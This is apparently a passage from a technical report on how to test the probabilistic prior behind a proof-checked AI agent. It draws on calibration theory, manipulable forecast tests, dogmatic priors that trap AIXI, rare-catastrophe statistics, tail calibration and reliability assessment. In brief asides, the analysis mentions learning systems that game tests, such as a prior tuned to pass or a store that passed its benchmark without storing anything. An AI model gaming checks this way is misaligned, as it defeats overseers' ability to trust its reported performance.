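Dawid thought it "doubtful, although not impossible" that some coherent prior could keep track of its own record and so be calibrated whatever happened. Oakes, in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, a one-page note of 1985, ruled this out. He imagines that the chance of rain depends on the forecast. If the forecast is *x*, it rains with probability

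$$f(x) = \begin{cases} x + \tfrac12 & \text{if } 0 \le x \le \tfrac12 \\ 1 - x & \text{if } \tfrac12 < x \le 1 \end{cases}$$

It rains 80 percent of the time after a forecast of 30 percent, and 10 percent of the time after a forecast of 90 percent. Since the frequency *f*(*x*) of rain after a forecast of *x* never equals *x*, every forecast that the forecaster keeps using is miscalibrated. Learning from the record doesn't help, because the weather also responds to the revised forecasts.

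*Failure of Calibration is Typical* (Belot 2013) uses a cruder adversary, who makes it snow exactly when the forecast is below 50 percent. The paper also shows that such failures are common in a topological sense. Suppose two players take turns extending a record of snowy and snowless days, each adding as many days as they like. The second player can always spoil the forecaster's calibration by contradicting the forecasts for long enough at every turn. Topologists therefore call the sequences on which the forecaster fails "typical". A coherent forecaster gives those same sequences a total probability of zero, and Belot asks whether it can be rational to be certain of success when the sequences on which one succeeds are rare in this sense.

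I don't think this is a reason to worry about ordinary weather forecasts, because a set can be rare in the topologist's sense and still have probability 1, and rain doesn't depend on the forecast. But an agent's forecasts affect which accidents it causes, because it chooses its actions partly on the basis of the prior's probabilities.

### Passing a test without knowing anything

The adversaries in Oakes's and Belot's arguments see the forecast before they choose the weather. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) showed that if the forecaster picks each forecast partly at random, and the adversary must choose the weather before the draw, the forecaster can be calibrated on any sequence without knowing any meteorology.

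Foster and Vohra (2011) give a short proof in *Calibration*, a survey of the work that followed. The forecaster chooses each day, for a large fixed number of days, from a grid of forecasts such as 0, 1, 2, … 100 percent. The forecaster wants a low calibration score, which is the average squared gap between each forecast and the frequency of rain on the days it was used, and the adversary wants a high one. If the adversary had to announce a strategy first, including the odds of any random choices in it, the forecaster could calculate the chance of rain each day and round it to the grid, which over many days would keep the score low. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, in a finite game where one player's loss is the other's gain, a player who may randomize can do as well without hearing the opponent's strategy as after hearing it. So some randomized rule keeps the expected score low against every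 possible sequence.

A harder test also checks calibration on selected days. Suppose the weather repeats two dry days and two wet ones, and a forecaster says 50 percent every day. The forecasts are calibrated overall, and on odd and even days taken separately, but not on days that follow two dry ones, when it always rains. The test could cover every admissible selection that a computer could carry out. According to Foster and Vohra's survey, Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra found randomized forecasts that pass all of these tests too, on every sequence.

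In 2003, Alvaro Sandroni proved a theorem that covers tests other than calibration. If a test reaches a verdict after a fixed number of days and has at least a 95 percent chance of passing a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, then someone who knows only the test can also pass it with at least a 95 percent chance, whatever the weather does. Keeping the test secret doesn't help, because a random choice among such tests is itself a test of this kind. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future‐Independent Tests*, extended the result to a wide class of tests that have no fixed deadline for failing the forecaster. Shmaya extended it to nearly any test that uses only the forecasts made along the sequence that actually occurred.

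Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, construct a test that an ignorant forecaster cannot pass. Such tests need the forecaster's whole theory, including what the forecaster would have predicted if the data had gone differently. A weather forecaster doesn't usually supply this, but an agent's builders have to, because the definition of EU contains probabilities for histories that never happen. So in principle, an agent's prior can be given tests that a human expert can avoid. The practical difficulty is that an ignorant forecaster can last for an extremely large number of periods before failing, as Foster and Vohra report for one test of this kind.

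Two other solutions they describe seem more usable. Lance Fortnow and Vohra found a quick test that an ignorant forecaster can pass only by factoring large numbers, which is probably infeasible. Testing is therefore somewhat more effective when the forecaster's computing power is limited. Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart require each of several forecasters to be calibrated on the days picked out by the others' forecasts. An ignorant forecaster cannot reliably pass this test if one of the others knows the true probabilities, but if none of them does, they may all pass some comparative tests together.

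Someone holding a proof can't conclude from a good calibration record alone that the prior contains knowledge of the world. How much weight to give the record depends on where the prior came from. Engineers who wrote down failure rates from experience were probably not using a minimax strategy to pass the examiner's test. A prior that a learning system adjusted until it passed that test deserves more suspicion, much like the key-value store that passed its benchmark without storing anything. A failed test is easier to interpret, because a good test seldom rejects correct forecasts. In *On Individual Risk* (2014), Dawid calls overall calibration a minimal "sanity check", which seems about right.

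### Calibration and information

Randomized forecasts can be calibrated yet nearly useless. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) illustrates what they lack with an example in which it rains on every odd day and stays dry on every even day. One forecaster says 100 percent on odd days and 0 percent on even days, while another says 50 percent every day. Both are perfectly calibrated in the long run, but only the first distinguishes rainy days from dry ones.

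Foster and Hart separate them with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. The Brier score is the sum of the calibration score and a refinement score, which measures how much the weather varies among days with the same forecast. The refinement score is zero if every such group of days is entirely wet or entirely dry. A third forecaster, who says 75 percent on odd days and 25 percent on even ones, separates the wet days from the dry ones perfectly but gives them the wrong probabilities.

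The last column of the table gives the average utility, calculated using the utilities from the start of the report, of a walker who relies on each set of forecasts to decide whether to take an umbrella.

| Forecasts (odd days, even days) | Calibration score | Refinement score | Brier score | Walker's average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.85 |
| 50%, 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
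| 75%, 25% | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.75 |

With those utilities, carrying the umbrella is the better choice whenever the chance of rain is above about 22 percent. The third walker therefore carries it every day, like the second, and gets no benefit from sorting the days better. But the third walker's problem is much easier to fix. Foster and Hart prove that replacing each forecast with the frequency of rain on earlier days with the same forecast lowers the Brier score in the long run by at least the calibration score, whatever the weather. Here the forecasts of 75 percent soon become 100 and those of 25 become 0, and the walker's average rises to 0.85. Relabelling cannot help the second walker, because a constant forecast of 50 percent does not distinguish one day from another.

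Admissible selections can also expose the missing information. Selecting only odd days, for example, immediately shows that the constant forecaster's probability doesn't match the frequency on those days. Dawid (1985), in *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability*, proves that two sequences of forecasts that both meet a sufficiently demanding calibration criterion must agree in the long run. This is because if one forecaster kept giving probabilities a tenth higher than the other, the days on which this happened would form a selection, and the frequency on those days couldn't match both. The values they agree on still depend on what information the forecasters are allowed to use. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) shows that a forecaster can stay calibrated while passing on less than he knows, and a suggester might be in that position.

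### Whether the guarantees survive a change of utilities

The Brier score uses squared errors, which are nobody's utility, so a forecaster who does well on it might do badly on a scale that reflects what the decision maker cares about. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) examines this problem for all bounded proper scoring rules. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster who knows the true probabilities minimizes the expected penalty by stating them.

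Every decision problem produces a rule of this kind. Let the decision maker choose the act that is best according to the forecast, and let the penalty be the utility of that act, with the sign reversed, once the outcome is known. Foster and Hart show that the calibration score under this rule is exactly the decision maker's regret, the average utility lost by not using the best rule. They also show that if the ordinary calibration score *K* goes to zero, the calibration score under every bounded proper rule does too. If *M* is a bound on how much the rule's penalties can vary, the score under that rule is at most

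$$M\sqrt{K}$$

So ordinary calibration is enough for anyone with bounded utilities to have no regret in the long run, even if the forecasts come from a randomized trick.

The square root matters a great deal for rare catastrophes. If the true chance of catastrophe in the plant example is 1 in 1,000, the long-run calibration score is only about 0.001 squared, which would look excellent. But √*K* is 0.001, twice the proved margin, and the fallback is the better choice. A calibration score is reassuring only if it is far smaller than the square of the margin.

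Comparisons between informative forecasters are less robust, because the ranking can depend on the scoring rule. In Foster and Hart's example, it rains on five days out of ten. Forecaster B says 20 percent on five days and 80 percent on the other five. Forecaster C says 50 percent on six days, 100 percent on two and 0 percent on two. Both are perfectly calibrated, and C has the better Brier score, 0.15 against 0.16. Under the spherical score, another well-known proper rule, B does slightly better.

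The order of B and C can also change between ordinary decisions. The walker with the umbrella averages 0.79 with C's forecasts and 0.76 with B's. Someone paid 1 for guessing correctly whether it will rain, and nothing otherwise, averages 0.7 with C and 0.8 with B. Builders who choose between two candidate priors by their Brier scores could therefore pick the one that is worse for the agent's actual utilities. Scoring the candidates on the decisions the agent will face is safer.

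### Actions that the agent never tries

All these results concern forecasts that somebody can compare with an outcome. But an agent sees only the consequences of the actions it takes, so its prior can be right about everything it observes and badly wrong about what other actions would have led to.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how bad this can get. They study AIXI, an idealized agent with unlimited computing power that maximizes expected reward under a universal prior, one that gives some positive weight to every computable environment. This is about as open-minded as a prior can be, and the true environment is on the list if it is computable at all. But the weights remain a matter of choice. Pick any computable policy π and any small number ε, and let ξ be an ordinary universal mixture of environments. Leike and Hutter define a further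 environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π. After the first departure from π, it gives a reward of 0 for ever. They call this outcome "hell". The dogmatic prior combines the two:

$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

While the agent follows π, both parts predict the same observations, so no observation can change their relative weights. With ε = 0.01, the agent remains about 99 percent sure that any departure leads to hell. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, the expected reward of departing is below 0.01, and the agent keeps to π as long as it expects more than that from π. Its forecasts may be excellent throughout. Dawid's theorem does not prevent this, because it covers only selections that keep producing cases, and selecting the days on which the agent departs from π produces none. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016),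 Leike's thesis, adapts the construction to other classes of environments by giving each environment a hellish twin with a much larger weight.

If π is the fallback policy, a dogmatic prior merely makes the agent useless, since nothing else will look worth doing. But π can be any computable policy, including one that departs from the fallback at every opportunity. Under that prior, using the fallback leads to hell, and the margin by which departing is proved better can be enormous. Requiring a larger margin does not protect against an error of this size, and since the agent never uses the fallback, its record will never contain the evidence needed to correct the error.

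Leike and Hutter also construct an *indifference prior* for an agent with a fixed lifetime. The prior averages over every way of scrambling the agent's actions, so nothing the agent does within its lifetime affects its expected reward. The target theorem would therefore be true of every action, however reckless.

Leike and Hutter's examples are deliberately perverse, and no builder would knowingly choose such a prior. But a prior doesn't have to be perverse for its bias about untried actions to last indefinitely. Leike and Hutter mention extra exploration as a remedy, but for dangerous actions that could mean risking the catastrophe to learn its probability. Exploring the fallback should be much less risky, because the fallback is supposed to be safe. The builders could make the agent use it at randomly chosen times and compare the results with the prior's predictions.

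### Is frequency the right standard for one decision?

Some subjectivists reject judging probabilities by frequencies. They hold that a probability expresses a person's opinion about a particular event, and that what happens in an infinite series of other events has no bearing on it. Lad (1984), in *The calibration question*, makes this objection and proposes a definition of calibration that applies to a person's entire body of opinion. Under that definition, every coherent opinion is well calibrated. He suggests that a subjectivist with a bad record may attribute some of it to luck, but must weigh this against the possibility of having known too little.

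Seidenfeld (1985), in *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules*, argues that long-run calibration doesn't help us choose between coherent forecasters who get feedback, since each is almost sure of achieving it. He thinks short-run calibration does harm because it rewards hedging. Suppose a forecaster has said 30 percent on ten days and it rained on five of them. The easiest way to improve the record is to forecast 30 percent on the next few days that are certain to be dry.

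Seidenfeld's complaint about hedging is a good reason to score forecasts with something like the Brier score as well. The rest of the objection has less force for someone deciding whether to act on a proof, because that person and the agent are different forecasters. Dawid notes that his dilemma would be harmless if the forecaster were a constructed statistical system, such as a program for medical diagnosis. Its users rely on it tentatively while it works and modify or discard it when its predictions conflict with reality. He suggests choosing in advance an event that the distribution makes very improbable, such as poor calibration over a long record, and doubting the distribution if the event occurs, but he could not give clear logical principles for doing this in detail.

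The bound from the previous section doesn't need a true distribution either. It holds for any *Q*, so a subjectivist can let *Q* be their own probabilities and ask how far the agent's prior is from those. Frequencies then serve as evidence.

Suppose an engineer must decide whether to approve the new plant settings. She is 95 percent confident in the prior's one-in-a-million probability of catastrophe, but thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the prior has missed something and the real figure is 1 in 100. Her own probability of catastrophe is then about 0.05 × 0.01, or 1 in 2,000. This is the break-even probability, so the proof gives her almost no reason to act. If she then learns that the agent has taken 300 comparable actions without a catastrophe, her probability falls to about 1 in 37,000 and the new settings look worthwhile. If one of the 300 had ended in catastrophe, she would be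 about 96 percent sure that the prior was wrong.

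## Designing the test and working out how much data it needs

The engineer's 300 uneventful actions are evidence about the prior only if nobody picked them because they were uneventful. To rule that out, the people running a test have to settle most of its details before the first outcome comes in. The procedure has five steps:

1. Record each prediction before its outcome. For every accepted action, log the observation, the expected utilities that the prior gives the action and the fallback, the proved margin, and the probability of any outcome that could reverse the verdict. Also write down how and when someone will measure the utility actually achieved.
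2. Fix the selection rule in advance. It must be an admissible selection, so it can use only what the forecaster knew at the time. "Every accepted change to the cooling system this year" qualifies. "Every change except those where an operator stepped in" does not, because operators step in when things are going wrong.
3. Group the predictions by their size, for example by expected utility or by the stated chance of an accident.
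4. In each group, compare the average predicted utility with the average realized utility.
5. State how large a gap chance alone could produce.

A prior fitted to the same log used for the test needs to be tested on fresh cases, because it may pass on that log and still predict other outcomes poorly.

Grouping forecasts by outcome instead of by prediction makes even perfectly calibrated forecasts look biased. Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, explains this with a shop that forecasts the daily sales of about 10,000 items. If the forecasts are right, the items with a forecast of ten sell ten on average. But every item that sold nothing had a forecast above zero, so those forecasts look too high. The day's best sellers mostly had an unusually good day, so their forecasts look too low. Similarly, an examiner who separates the actions that went badly from those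 that went well will find the prior too optimistic about the first group and too pessimistic about the second, however good the prior is. Narrow groups of predictions give more information than wide ones, but they leave fewer outcomes in each group to average.

The last step usually uses the standard error, which is the standard deviation of the realized utilities divided by the square root of their number. Suppose a walker carries an umbrella on 100 walks, expecting rain with a probability of 30 percent each time, and the predicted average utility is 0.77. If it rains on only one day in ten, the realized average is about 0.79, with a standard error of 0.003. The gap is nearly seven standard errors, so 100 walks are more than enough to show that the prior is wrong.

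### Accepted actions and the missing comparison

The walker in that example did better than predicted, but lost utility by misjudging the fallback of leaving the umbrella at home, which would have averaged 0.90. The walker can work this out afterwards because carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the rain. But an agent that changes a plant's settings also changes what happens next, so nobody can observe what the old settings would have done on the same day.

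The record of days when the agent used the fallback because it had no proof is a poor substitute. If the suggester finds improvements mainly when the plant is running badly, that record consists mostly of good days, and the accepted actions look worse than they are. Finding improvements mainly in calm conditions would make the accepted actions look better than they are.

The test also has to use accepted actions rather than a sample of everything the agent might have done. Suppose every new setting is exactly as good as the fallback, but the prior overrates half of them by 0.0005 and underrates the other half by the same amount. The average predicted advantage over all the settings is zero, which is correct, so a test on randomly chosen settings would pass this prior. But the suggester can find proofs only for the overrated half, so the proved margin of every accepted action is 0.0005 too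 high.

### Holding back a random share

The builders can recover the missing comparison by adding a random draw each time the verifier accepts a proof, to decide whether the agent takes the proved action or the fallback. The draw must come after the proof, and the suggester must not be able to predict it. Otherwise, the suggester could save its weaker proposals for occasions when the agent will use the fallback. Because chance alone decides which occasions go in each group, the difference between the groups' average realized utilities is an unbiased estimate of the proved actions' average advantage over the fallback. The examiner compares that estimate with the average proved margin. The agent keeps its original guarantee because it still takes only proved actions or the fallback.

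The cost is the advantage that the agent gives up on the held-back occasions. Let *n* be the number of occasions with a valid proof, *h* the share held back, and *s* the standard deviation of utility from ordinary daily variation, which we take to be the same in both groups. The standard error of the estimated advantage is

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{n\,h\,(1-h)}}$$

If *s* is 0.002 and the builders want a standard error of 0.000125, a quarter of the plant's proved margin of 0.0005, then *n* × *h* × (1 − *h*) must be 256.

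| Share held back | Occasions needed | Occasions held back | Total utility given up if the margin is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 1,020 | 512 | 0.26 |
| 10% | about 2,840 | 284 | 0.14 |
| 1% | about 25,900 | 259 | 0.13 |

Beyond a certain point, holding back a smaller share saves little and mainly makes the test take longer, because the estimate needs at least 256 runs of the fallback whatever the share. A share of around 10 percent looks like a reasonable compromise here, with a total loss of about a seventh of one catastrophe. If the proofs are misleading, the holdback saves utility instead of losing it.

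The method doesn't work for a single irreversible action, since there is no series of occasions to split between the two options. If one run affects the next, the builders would have to randomize over longer periods. Otherwise, if the new settings wear out a valve on Monday and the fallback runs on Tuesday, they may blame the fallback for the damage.

Its most serious weakness is that the standard error covers only the variation in the sample. Suppose the true chance of catastrophe under the new settings is 1 in 1,000, which makes the fallback the better choice. In the 50 percent design, there would be a 60 percent chance that none of the 512 runs of the new settings ended in catastrophe. The estimate would then confirm the full margin of 0.0005 with a small standard error but leave out the loss that matters most, so rare catastrophes need a separate count.

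### When nothing has gone wrong yet

If the chance of catastrophe is *p* on every trial and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of *p* at which such a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

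$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the rule of three, which Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who read reports of operations with no complications. They credit the formula to Hanley and advise using it for more than 30 patients. For example, a surgeon who has had no complications in 100 operations can't rule out a complication rate of 3 percent.

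In the plant example, it takes about 6,000 trials without a catastrophe to check that the chance of one is below the break-even probability of 1 in 2,000. Checking the prior's figure of one in a million would take 3 million trials. At one trial a day, the first test would last 16 years and the second more than 8,000. If the proof's utilities cover a single step, it requires only the first test. If they cover 100 steps, the break-even probability falls to about 1 in 100,000 and the number of trials rises to 300,000.

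A single catastrophe during the test raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, so the examiner would need about 9,500 trials in total to get it below 1 in 2,000. The trials would have to take place on a simulator or a small test rig, because a catastrophe on the real plant means losing nearly everything, and 6,000 trials at the break-even probability would cause three on average. The examiner would also need some reason to think that the simulator or rig fails in the same ways as the plant.

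Trials that share their conditions also count for less. A company with 1,000 identical machines could collect 6,000 trials in six days, but if a fault appears only in freezing weather, six warm days give no information about it. In the extreme case, the 6,000 trials fall into 60 batches that each succeed or fail as a whole, so they count as only 60 trials and the upper limit is 1 in 20. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) develops a cautious way to assess software when the tests may not be independent.

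Using the upper limit as a safe estimate in the expected utility calculation can backfire. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns against it and recommends using all the available information and the full range of uncertainty. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several limits compounds the pessimism, and that comparisons between options can become incoherent. Suppose the new settings have run 2,000 times and the fallback 1,000 times, both without a catastrophe. Their upper limits are 0.0015 and 0.003. With these figures, the new settings beat the fallback by about 0.002, which is four times the proved margin, but nearly all of that advantage arises because the fallback was tested less.

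### The limits for ultra-reliable software

Software engineers met the same problem decades ago, when regulators began to ask for extremely low failure rates. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses a requirement that civil aircraft have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10 percent chance of such a failure, so the requirement isn't absurd. Littlewood and Strigini ask whether anyone could show that a given program meets it.

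They assume that failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate. For an observer with no prior knowledge of that rate, the probability that a program survives another *t* hours after *t*₀ hours without failure is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000. To get an even chance of a billion hours, the observer would have to watch it run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Strong prior beliefs shorten the test, but then the conclusion comes mostly from those beliefs. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, someone who wants an even chance of a million hours but can test for only a thousand has to more or less believe the program is that reliable before the test starts.

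Littlewood and Strigini then look for evidence that could justify such a belief. A good record of earlier projects gives only limited support. If a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, an observer who knows nothing else about it should give the next project a success probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is only 11/12 after ten successes. Running several independently written versions of a program also helps, but they tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, so we can't simply multiply their failure probabilities. Littlewood and Strigini also consider proofs, but these don't close the model gap.

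Repairing faults as they appear also brings diminishing returns, since the faults that cause the most frequent failures tend to show up first. In the test data for one command and control system, after 40 failures the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. Correcting a prior after each surprise probably brings similarly diminishing returns, with the rarest errors found last.

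Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reviewed their earlier argument after about 20 years and found its basic message still valid. They said that the limit on what testing can establish depends on the system and the evidence, although readers had commonly taken them to set a fixed limit. Cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but it was now in doubt whether the test equipment was trustworthy and could recognize a failure. They also complained that nobody was collecting figures on how often "proved" properties turned out to be false, which would be very useful to anyone who has a proof.

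The most practical response in the 1993 paper is to design the surrounding system so that the software doesn't have to be ultra-reliable. Under British nuclear guidelines of the time, safety assessments could never assume a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 for critical software, which meant adding separate safety mechanisms. If an independent shutdown system cut the loss from a failure at the plant to a hundredth of its present size, the break-even probability would rise from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 20, and about 60 trials without a failure would be enough to check it. The shutdown system would need its own tests, but it could be much simpler than the prior.

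### Searching for the worst reasonable prior

The engineer needed only 300 clean trials to approve the plant settings, rather than 6,000, because she started with beliefs of her own. One fairly arbitrary belief was that any error in the prior would mean a chance of exactly 1 in 100. Conservative Bayesian inference avoids such choices. The assessor states only the probabilities she can defend, and the method finds the prior that gives the worst conclusion while still agreeing with them.

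Suppose she will say only that she is 95 percent sure that the chance of catastrophe is at most one in a million. The other 5 percent could be anywhere above that. After 300 clean trials, the worst case is that the chance is near 1 in 300, which is dangerous but could easily have produced no catastrophe so far. If she puts the whole 5 percent there, her probability of catastrophe on the next trial is about 1 in 16,000. That is higher than the 1 in 37,000 she got with the arbitrary figure of 1 in 100, but the new settings still look worthwhile.

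The number of trials needed depends heavily on the engineer's 95 percent confidence in the prior. At that level, 38 clean trials are enough to bring her worst-case probability below 1 in 2,000. At 50 percent, she would need about 560. With no initial confidence, no number of trials would be enough, because the worst case could always put all her belief on a high chance of catastrophe and treat the clean record as luck. This agrees with Littlewood and Strigini's findings. The engineer should therefore spend at least as much effort on justifying her confidence as on running the trials.

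Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, give exact solutions for software that acts on demand, such as the protection system of a nuclear power plant. Their tables show that a prior chosen for convenience can understate the testing needed. An assessor whose prior treats all failure probabilities between 0 and 1 as equally likely needs 4,602 demands without failure to be 99 percent sure that the software will handle the next 46. An assessor who uses that prior only to assign probabilities to three broad ranges of failure probability needs between 39,000 and 47,000, depending on where the ranges begin and end. Some claims about the next 500 or 1,000 demands also need 4,602 under the first approach but can need as many as 52,000 under the second.

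After one failure, the totals for the claim about 46 demands rise to 9,229 under the first prior and to between 52,000 and 63,000 in the worst case. If the top range starts at too high a failure probability, no number of successes after a single failure will be enough. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work showing that, after a fault is repaired, it is more cautious to keep the whole record and assume the repair changed nothing than to restart the count from zero.

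They stress that the worst prior for one claim may not be the worst for another, so an assessor has to work it out separately for each claim. The calculation also assumes independent trials, and Salako and Muhammad report that even small departures from independence can have a significant effect.

### Judging forecasts only after disasters

People often examine a forecast only after a disaster. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that this rewards forecasters who always predict disaster. One of its examples is the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, which killed 309 people. A court convicted six scientists of manslaughter for failing to warn the public, and they were not acquitted until 2015.

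Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes from a bell curve whose centre shifts from case to case. One forecaster knows the centre each time and makes the best possible forecast. Another, the "extremist", also knows the centre but always adds 2.5, which is more than twice the standard deviation of the outcomes. Over all cases, the best forecaster has a mean squared error of 0.67 and the extremist has 6.96. But on the largest 5 percent of outcomes, the extremist has the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12. The effect is strongest when outcomes are hard to predict, as accidents usually are. When the simulated outcomes were highly predictable, the best forecaster had the lower error on the extreme cases too.

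One prior for the plant might correctly give every action a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, while another always gives 50 percent. After a catastrophe, the first prior's Brier score is almost 1 and the second's is 0.25. Over a million actions with one catastrophe, the first averages about 0.000001 and the second still averages 0.25. An accident investigation can reveal what the model left out, but it isn't a fair way to choose between priors.

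The examiner can still give extremes more weight, as long as every case is scored. Lerch and colleagues recommend scoring rules that assess only the part of the forecast above some threshold, but apply to all occasions, including those without an extreme event. A forecaster who wrongly predicts an extreme then gets a worse score. Under one of these rules, the best forecaster scores 0.018 and the extremist 0.575, where lower is better. But such rules don't make up for a shortage of data. In several of the simulations, statistical tests based on an ordinary unweighted score were better at identifying the right forecast.

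### How the scoring rule can change the ranking

The choice of rule matters even among serious forecasters. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines why studies disagree about whether AI weather models predict extremes better than physics-based ones. It compares three AI models with HRES, the main physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on forecasts of the same record-breaking heat, cold and wind in 2022, made up to ten days ahead.

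When Biegert and colleagues scored only the occasions on which a record was broken, HRES generally came first. They then scored all occasions with a rule that emphasizes values beyond the old record, and HRES came last by a wide margin at longer lead times. Finally, they corrected each model's systematic errors before scoring, so that the score measured only how informative the forecasts were. No model was consistently best on that score.

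The figures for heat records explain most of the reversal:

| Model | Records that the model missed | Predicted records that did not occur | Predicted records per actual record |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics-based) | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast (AI) | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora (AI) | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather (AI) | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

HRES raises more false alarms than the AI models but misses fewer records. Developers usually train AI weather models to minimize the average error, which encourages forecasts near the middle of the likely range. Scoring only the actual records ignores false alarms, while the second rule penalizes a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size. Biegert and colleagues found that the models contained roughly similar amounts of information about extremes, and that the rankings differed mainly because the rules penalized different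 kinds of miscalibration.

A miss is about 2,000 times as bad as a false alarm here, so neither of the first two rules would suit the plant. The examiner should choose a rule that reflects this ratio before seeing which prior does best under it.

### Calibration in the tail

A scoring rule combines several kinds of error into one number, and some errors about extremes hardly change that number. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, cite a proof that no proper scoring rule can reliably distinguish the true distribution from one with the wrong tail. They propose checking the tail directly, with one check on how often the outcome exceeds a high threshold and another on how far it exceeds it.

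Let *Y* be the outcome, *t* the threshold, and *F* the forecast, where *F*(*t*) is the stated probability that *Y* will be at most *t*. Let *F*ₜ be what the forecast implies about the size of the excess, *Y* − *t*, once *Y* has passed the threshold. A forecaster is tail calibrated, in the basic version of the definition, if both of the following hold as *t* approaches the largest possible outcome:

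$$\frac{P(Y > t)}{E[1 - F(t)]} \to 1, \qquad P\bigl(F_t(Y - t) \le u \mid Y > t\bigr) \to u \ \text{ for every } u \text{ from 0 to 1}$$

The first condition compares the actual frequency of exceeding the threshold with the average forecast probability. The second requires that, among the cases beyond the threshold, the excess falls in the lowest tenth of its forecast distribution a tenth of the time, and likewise for each of the other tenths.

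Both parts matter in the plant. Suppose its one-in-a-million figure comes from two estimates, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a pressure surge and a 1 in 1,000 chance that a surge bursts the vessel. A few thousand runs would roughly check the first estimate. But if half of all surges burst the vessel, the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 2,000 and the new settings lose their advantage. Those few thousand runs would include only a handful of surges from which to discover this.

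A forecast can also be calibrated overall but wrong in the tail. Allen and colleagues describe an "unfocused" forecaster of a quantity that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each forecast is an equal mixture of the correct curve and the same curve shifted by 1, up or down at random. The two biases cancel exactly in the standard check, so the outcome falls below the forecast's 10 percent point 10 percent of the time, below its 50 percent point half the time, and so on for every percentage. But the forecaster gives outcomes more than three standard deviations above the true centre an average probability of 0.64 percent, almost five times their actual frequency of 0.13 percent.

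Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, found the more dangerous kind of error in real forecasts. They trained three types of model to predict wind speeds at 124 British weather stations three days ahead, and treated speeds above 12.5 metres per second as extreme. The simplest model was well calibrated overall but underestimated how strong the extreme winds would be, and more flexible models did not solve the problem. They also trained the same neural network 100 times, changing only the random elements. The resulting networks were almost equally accurate and well calibrated overall, but in the tail some were reasonably calibrated and others were badly wrong. Choosing among them by overall score would therefore leave calibration in the tail more or less to chance.

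They then tried two changes to the training. One added a direct penalty for miscalibration in the tail, and the other gave extra weight to errors above the threshold. The table shows the change in each kind of miscalibration on new data, where a negative figure is an improvement.

| Model | Change to the training | Tail miscalibration | Overall miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple statistical model | Tail penalty | −65% | +187% |
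| Simple statistical model | Extra weight | −45% | +14% |
| Neural network with a fixed type of curve | Tail penalty | −2% | +16% |
| Neural network with a fixed type of curve | Extra weight | −49% | −10% |
| Neural network that generates samples | Tail penalty | −57% | +42% |
| Neural network that generates samples | Extra weight | −49% | −1% |

The simple model had very little overall miscalibration to begin with, so an increase of 187 percent is still small. In absolute terms, its tail improved by more than the rest got worse. On these figures, extra weight seems the safer choice, since it roughly halved the tail miscalibration of all three models and did little harm elsewhere.

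When a proof's margin depends on a catastrophe, it would be worth losing some accuracy about ordinary outcomes to predict extreme ones better. But the method needs examples of those extremes. About one wind speed in 40 exceeded the threshold in the training data, and Wessel and colleagues write that they would have liked to study higher thresholds but did not have enough data. The plant's break-even catastrophe is 50 times rarer than a wind speed above the threshold they used.

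## Checking reactor and Space Shuttle risk estimates against experience

Engineers calculate the chance of a reactor or spacecraft accident from a model of how the system might fail, because they can't wait for thousands of accidents before estimating it. The builders of an agent's prior would have to do much the same. Both industries have had a few accidents since they began making these estimates, so we can compare some of the estimates with experience.

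### How engineers calculate the chance of a rare accident

Engineers call the method probabilistic risk assessment. NASA (2016) defines it by three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what would the consequences be? Analysts start from an initiating event, such as the loss of a reactor's outside power supply, and use an event tree to lay out the ways the safety systems might respond. For each safety system, they draw a fault tree, which breaks the system's failure down into failures of ordinary parts like pumps and valves. They then multiply the probabilities along each path through the event tree and add up the results for the paths that end in an accident.

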